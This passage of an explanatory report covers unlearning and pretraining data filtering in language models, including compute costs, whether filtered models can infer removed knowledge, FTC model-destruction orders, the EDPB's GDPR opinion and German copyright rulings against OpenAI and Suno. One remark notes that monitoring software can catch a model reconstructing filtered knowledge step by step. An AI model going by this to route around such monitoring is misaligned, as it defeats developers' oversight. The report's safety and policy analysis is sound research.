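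That ratio applies only if nobody prepared for the removal and only retraining from scratch is good enough. With masking, the removal itself takes almost no computation, but preparing for it takes an extra 5 or 6% during pretraining, about as much as adding biology later. So how much computation forgetting takes depends heavily on whether the developer knew in advance what the model would have to forget.

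### Whether a model can work out what was left out

A capable model might recover the missing knowledge from the data that remain. Part of this problem is leakage. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Token filtering and masking can reduce such leakage, but they can't stop a model from inferring the missing knowledge by combining facts its developer meant to keep.

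Whether a model can work out knowledge that was filtered from its training data depends on the kind of knowledge. It can't deduce an arbitrary date, but it may be able to deduce how a biological process works from general principles. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* draws this distinction formally. If training never uses the harmful data, the weights contain no information about that particular sample, but what the model learns from safe data may still help it with the harmful task.

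The experiments show little sign of such inference so far. Multiplication is repeated addition, yet the oracle trained on addition learned multiplication much more slowly than a network that had previously learned multiplication. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did no better than guessing when they weren't shown the answer options, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

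But these weak models are a poor test of the objection. The largest had 6.9 billion weights and scored lower than other open models of its size. It was not trained to follow instructions, and it answered questions without reasoning at length first. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few samples that a filter misses or from material they find with a search tool.

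Later work in 2026 has not settled the matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data and whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It also cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. *DETER* (2026) starts from the premise that a model can still learn a subject after careful filtering. It therefore uses some of the filtered-out documents during pretraining, in updates that suppress the subject.

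The objection applies equally to masking and distillation, which also aim to preserve the model's other knowledge. Even so, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge step by step produces more text in which monitoring software can detect the attempt.

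## What developers do when learned material has to be removed

A company that has to remove something from a released model can try to make the model unlearn it, retrain without it, block it in the outputs or withdraw the model. If companies kept retraining or withdrawing models, that might suggest they found unlearning unreliable. But regulators and courts often limit their options, and may care more about how a company got its data than about what remains in the weights.

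### Orders to destroy models

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required a company to delete models built on misused data for the first time, according to the law firm Skadden (2021). The company, Everalbum, had developed facial recognition using photos that people uploaded to its app, Ever. The Harvard publication JOLT Digest reports that Everalbum marketed the technology to businesses under a different name. The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users about facial recognition and of keeping photos from deactivated accounts.

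The FTC later used similar terms in settlements with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. WW's Kurbo program had collected children's data without the required parental notice and consent, and the Rite Aid case concerned facial recognition. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* and *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quote the first two orders. The Rite Aid terms come from the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

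| Company | Data to delete | Models to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, and data from users who did not give express consent within 90 days | Any developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information |
| WW (Kurbo) | Children's data collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents consented later | Any developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from Kurbo |
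| Rite Aid | Customers' photos and videos used or collected in connection with facial recognition | Any derived "in whole or in part" from those photos and videos |

None of the three clauses makes an exception for a model that has unlearned the data. Even if only one photo in a million came from the Ever app, Everalbum still used that photo to develop the model, and changing the weights later would not change that fact. The wording would not cover a new model trained only on other data, although Rite Aid also had to stop using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

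The orders are more lenient about data than about models. According to the FTC's announcement of the Kurbo settlement, WW could keep a child's data if a parent later agreed. The clause on models has no such exception, so WW might have been allowed to keep a child's records but not a model built from them.

WW had 90 days to destroy the models, and Rite Aid had 45. Both had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Rite Aid also had to identify other companies that had received the photos or models, tell those companies to delete them, and demand written confirmation. The FTC relied on testimony about what the companies had done, which makes sense because weights alone can't prove a deletion.

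These orders are weak evidence of how much computation unlearning takes. They concerned facial recognition and a weight-loss program, not large language models, and the FTC had another reason to demand destruction. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, who wanted Everalbum to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Even perfect unlearning that took no computation would not have served his purpose if it left Everalbum with most of the model's value.

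### Personal data in European law

Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate whether the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, extends to models trained on personal data. One question is whether a trained model contains personal data. Researchers often assume that the right does extend to these models.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, addressed that question at the request of the Irish authority. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

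- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not.

Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Under this standard, a company that has only suppressed someone's phone number might have a defence if it keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers train the model. It is unlikely to have one if it publishes the weights.

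When a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The authority has to choose a proportionate measure, and may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the company could fix the problem by retraining. The EDPB therefore allows more alternatives to destruction than the FTC's clauses do.

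The EDPB also mentions unlearning, but only as one of the extra measures a company can take to reduce the effect on people's privacy. These include output filters and later training meant "to remove or suppress personal data". These measures can strengthen a company's case that it has a legitimate interest in using the data, but they don't prove that the data are gone.

If a company can demonstrate that using a model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the original training was unlawful. Claiming that the model is anonymous isn't enough. But Ren and colleagues found no conclusive way to verify that material has been removed from a large language model.

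Retraining would avoid the uncertainty about the weights, but the company would first have to identify the data to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a company to remove pictures of them from an image generator's training set. The company would have to decide whether to delete family photos that also show other people, and photos where the person appears only in the background.

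European law has accepted suppression for search engines. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on requests to remove links from Google's results. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to hide the information from searches in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from its underlying storage. The ruling does not settle whether suppression would satisfy a deletion request about a language model.

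### Songs stored in a model

German copyright cases have addressed more directly whether a model contains what it learned. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form they could reproduce, and that this counted as copying. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* identifies the models as versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT.

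The court's test for memorisation resembles a recovery experiment. According to the editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorised a work by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. The prompt's simplicity matters because a prompt containing the lyrics could supply the answer. As in the recovery experiments, a failed attempt would not show that the song is gone from the weights.

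The Munich Regional Court held that an exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the exception covers copying to prepare training data but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's objection that models learn statistical relationships and don't store retrievable copies of their training data. This is compatible with part of the court's finding, since the weights can enable the model to reproduce the lyrics without containing them in a separate file. The two sides disagree about whether such a model legally counts as a copy.

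The court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on any infrastructure in Germany. An output filter might stop ChatGPT from showing the lyrics, but it would leave them in the weights. Moving the model to servers abroad would end its storage in Germany but leave the weights unchanged. Retraining without the lyrics could address both parts of the order if OpenAI also found the copies on other web pages.

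The same court applied similar reasoning to recorded music on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, whose model generates songs, over the music of six well-known works, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court found that Suno had copied the works in training, in the model and in the songs it generated.

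Suno argued that its weights held only general patterns, and that GEMA's detailed prompts had steered the model towards the originals. Because the prompts did not include the melodies, a close match is good evidence that the model had learned them. But lyrics restrict which melodies fit, so a comparison with a model never trained on these songs would strengthen the evidence.

Bogen and colleagues warn that even this comparison would be hard to interpret in a copyright case. Under US law, a company can defend itself by showing that it created a similar work independently. It might therefore retrain a model without the disputed song and show that the new model produces much the same thing. But the similarity could come from cover versions or other copies left in the training data. A different output wouldn't be conclusive either, since two models trained on identical data can give different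 results.

The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor Gericht* (2026) notes that the amount has not been set and that Suno can appeal. Neither Munich ruling was final when these sources reported on it, so the rulings do not yet show whether a company would alter, replace or withdraw a model to comply.

### Removing information and preventing outputs

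Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing the influence of particular training data and keeping certain content out of the system's output. They also argue that achieving one goal does not guarantee the other.

A model can still reveal private information about someone after a developer removes their data. If the developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients, a user who enters that patient's age and address might still get a correct guess about their health. Removal would resolve a complaint that the developer had used the records without consent, but it would not be enough to keep the patient's illness private.

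Preventing an output can require a company to keep the information it wants to hide. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images that others might share without their consent, so that it could recognise and remove copies from its platform.

Attempts to make models safer run into similar difficulties. A user can supply removed information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with their filtered models. To keep a model from working out how to make a toxic substance, developers might have to remove all school chemistry. Even a harmless answer might give a user with dangerous plans the one detail they were missing, and neither removal nor an output filter can control how people use an answer.

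Bogen and colleagues conclude that many people who ask for unlearning mainly care about a model's outputs, so researchers who want to influence policy should perhaps focus on outputs too. They also want policymakers to define reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results. This advice is sensible for a company that runs its own chatbot, but less helpful once a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't make other people use its filters.

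The Munich rulings also weaken the case for focusing on outputs. Bogen and colleagues wrote that US courts had so far rejected claims that models themselves were derivative works. If higher courts in Germany agree that memorised lyrics or melodies make a model a copy, hiding them from users will not solve the legal problem there. Developers would then need to remove the material from the model itself, and both SISA and filtering of the pretraining data have to be planned before training.

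### Why companies' choices are weak evidence of cost

A company's choice shows which option it preferred, but not how much the others would have cost. Suppose it could license disputed songs for $10 million, remove them reliably for $11 million, or retrain without them for $50 million. It would probably buy the licence, and it would do the same if reliable removal cost $1 billion. Suno admitted that it had trained on GEMA's songs but denied that it owed payment. If a dispute like this ends with a licence, the songs can stay in the model and nobody has to find out how hard they are to remove.

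Legal standards also affect how much removal a company will pay for. If a regulator accepts an output filter as a reasonable effort, the company has little reason to change the weights, even if a good method exists. If an order covers every model developed partly with certain data, as the FTC's did, the company gains nothing by making a model unlearn that data. A company might also withdraw a model mainly because it already has a better one to sell.

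Without a court order, a developer could still unlearn some material before releasing the next version of a model, or leave it out of the next pretraining run, and not tell anyone. The lack of a public report therefore doesn't show that the developer kept the material.
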